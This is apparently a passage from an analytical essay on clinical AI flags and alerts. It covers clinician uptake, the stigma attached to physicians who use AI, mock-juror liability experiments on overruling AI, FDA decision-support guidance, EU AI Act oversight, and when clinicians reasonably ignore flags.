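Yang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intention rather than behaviour. A clinician who agrees in a questionnaire that an LLM would be useful may still not open a flag at the end of a shift, because doing so means putting off other work.

The deployments suggest a large difference between how much clinicians approve of a tool and how much they use it. In the five emergency departments, clinicians accepted nearly every output they reviewed but left most outputs unopened. The six Wisconsin clinicians who answered a survey all liked an alert that their colleagues usually dismissed. Use can also change while the software stays the same, as it did at Penda, where coaching and feedback got clinicians to act on more red alerts.

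Surveys are better for finding obstacles than for predicting use. If a survey shows that clinicians don't know who is responsible for a missed flag, the hospital can settle that before launch. But the hospital has to run a pilot and count how often clinicians open the flags to learn whether they will use them.

### What colleagues and patients think

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional physician who recommended a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each clinician read one of three versions of the story.

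| How the physician decided | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the main tool for deciding | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Clinicians thought less of colleagues who used AI, but using it only to verify a decision removed a little over half of this penalty. The same clinicians rated AI as mildly useful for accurate assessment (4.30 on a seven-point scale). These views can be consistent, because a colleague might reasonably suspect that a physician who needs AI to choose a diabetes drug has other gaps in their knowledge.

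The invitation went to a list of about 4,000 clinicians, so those who responded may be unusual. They also answered in August and September 2024, when fewer doctors used AI, and the penalty may have shrunk since.

Patients also seem to think less of physicians who use AI, even for administration. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 on average when the description didn't mention AI, 3.71 when the physician used it for administration, and 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis. The differences were small, but the adults were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI.

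Using text labels probably carries less of a stigma. A hospital shows them to everyone, so reading one doesn't make a clinician look less skilled. Within a team, clinicians may even feel pressure to go along with a label. One doctor whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed expected predictions to become "bargaining chips" between colleagues, because people trust a number on a screen more than someone's intuition. A nurse who thinks a message labeled "urgent" is routine could find it hard to argue against the label.

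### What mock jurors think of a radiologist who overrules AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court or take years, so researchers study liability with invented cases. In *Fault Lines*, Garris (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the patient sued.

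| What the AI did | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The case didn't mention AI | 56% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants were much less forgiving of the radiologist for missing the bleed when the AI had caught it, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same each time. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn it isn't.

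The team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. The AI correctly flagged the scan in both versions of the case, and the radiologist overruled it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The difference of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 33. (Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes participants as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single read. The counts give 41%.)

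Clinicians have a legal reason to commit to an answer before seeing a label, and doing so also keeps their clinical judgement independent. Participants seem to have rewarded the effort of the second reading, since that reading did not help the patient in the story.

### Rejecting advice about treatment

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on treatment by repeating an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the scenario, an AI recommends either the standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful physician could have made the same decision.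 They included German physicians, whose views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and physician's response | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
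| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' third rating, presumably a slip for 6.07.)

All three groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. They rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as about equally reasonable. A physician who rejects the nonstandard dose gives the standard one, so the table also shows how much the AI's recommendation raised the rating of each dose. Among US adults, it raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. Among German physicians, it raised the rating by 0.76 points for a nonstandard dose and 0.24 points for a standard one.

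No average fell below the midpoint of 4, so most participants probably found even the least popular choice defensible. Participants answered in 2023 and 2024, and they were rating a decision rather than reaching a verdict.

### Blame for ignoring a flag and for following one

If a clinician ignores a correct flag, a record of the warning remains. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that traditional legal doctrine puts responsibility on the clinician, so a clinician who follows a wrong flag can't simply blame the software. In the Brown experiment, half of the participants still sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake.

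Participants sided with the patient about 25 percentage points more often when the radiologist had overruled a correct AI than when both had missed the bleed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State Health News that this liability risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients face unnecessary tests and worry as a result. If one flag in six is correct and a cautious clinician orders a scan for each, five patients are scanned unnecessarily for every one who needed it.

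Having no AI would be legally safer for a hospital only if the AI prevented few mistakes. Suppose that without AI, radiologists miss 100 bleeds, every patient sues and 56% win. Suppose that with AI, the tool flags every bleed that radiologists still miss, and 75% of those patients win. If radiologists then miss 75 bleeds, the hospital loses about 56 cases, the same as before. A tool that prevents more than a quarter of the misses would therefore reduce the number of lost cases, even though patients who sue win more often.

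But a flag can't help if nobody opens it. In these experiments, the radiologist considered the AI's finding and disagreed. Jurors might be harsher on a doctor who never looked at the finding, or more lenient if they heard how many prompts that doctor gets in a day. I don't know of an experiment that tests this. Until there is one, clinicians have a fair reason to object to a tool whose output they won't have time to read, even if it is accurate.

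Publishing a label's positive predictive value could protect clinicians who overrule it. A radiologist who dismissed a proofreading tool's flag could point out that most of its flags were false, much as error rates helped the radiologist in the Brown experiment.

### The FDA's rules on reviewing a recommendation

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software has to meet four conditions:

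1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, which can include the text of a radiology report.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how developers built and tested the software, and on what data. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and anything that is missing. The label "high risk" alone would probably not meet this condition. A label that links to the radiologist's sentence partly meets it, but the clinician would also need to know how the tool performed in testing.

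The agency cites automation bias as a reason for these rules and notes that it gets worse under time pressure. It holds that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. An alert that detects a possible stroke or sepsis from the patient's record therefore remains a device, but software that finds low bone density in a radiologist's report and lists options for follow-up can qualify for exemption. By this logic, software that labels a message about a numb arm "needs follow-up" is much more likely to be exempt than software that labels it "urgent".

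Many labels give only one answer, which the FDA may treat as directing the clinician. The agency's March 2026 slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but the FDA still intends to regulate it if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

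These conditions require the software to make review possible, but they don't require anyone to do the review. Review also doesn't always prevent mistakes, since the physicians who gave up right answers after reading CORA's citations had reviewed the basis for its advice. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't settle who pays when a patient sues.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

In the United States, giving clinicians the chance to review a recommendation can help keep software outside device regulation. In the EU, by contrast, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of systems classed as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly and override it. Article 14 also explicitly requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation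 bias.

Awareness may not achieve much, since planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the Pakistan trial despite their training.

The Act as passed in 2024 applies these requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. Article 14 therefore did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

### When refusing is reasonable

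Checking a flag is worthwhile if its PPV times the benefit of catching a real case outweighs the time the check takes. With the best radiology proofreader, finding each real error takes about six minutes of reading. That is a short time to catch a tumour recorded on the wrong side, but a long time to catch a harmless date error. A radiologist who refuses to use the tool because most of its flags are false has a reasonable objection, but the decision also depends on how serious the real errors are.

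Clinicians are right to refuse some tools. The flags on Medicaid patients' messages were nearly uninformative, so a nurse who ignored them and read the messages in order of arrival would protect the patients whose hazards the flags had missed.

Clinicians have much less reason to refuse these tools for incidental findings, where they rarely disputed the outputs they opened. Leaving the prompt closed saves the clinician a minute, but the patient may go home without hearing about a nodule. In the emergency department with a nurse navigator, about one report in 120 led to a new cancer diagnosis. If each report took five minutes, that would be ten hours of work per cancer. Some of those cancers would have been found anyway, but most people would still think the time well spent.

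Clinicians can also be right to refuse work that the hospital should do. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room may reasonably leave a lung nodule for later, because it is rarely urgent. The patient still needs to hear about it, so this is reasonable only if the hospital has someone else to follow it up.

A review of ignored flags, like the one suggested for the Wisconsin alert, would help a hospital judge whether staff had good reasons for ignoring them. If most of the flags were wrong, or someone had already dealt with them, the staff were right to ignore them.
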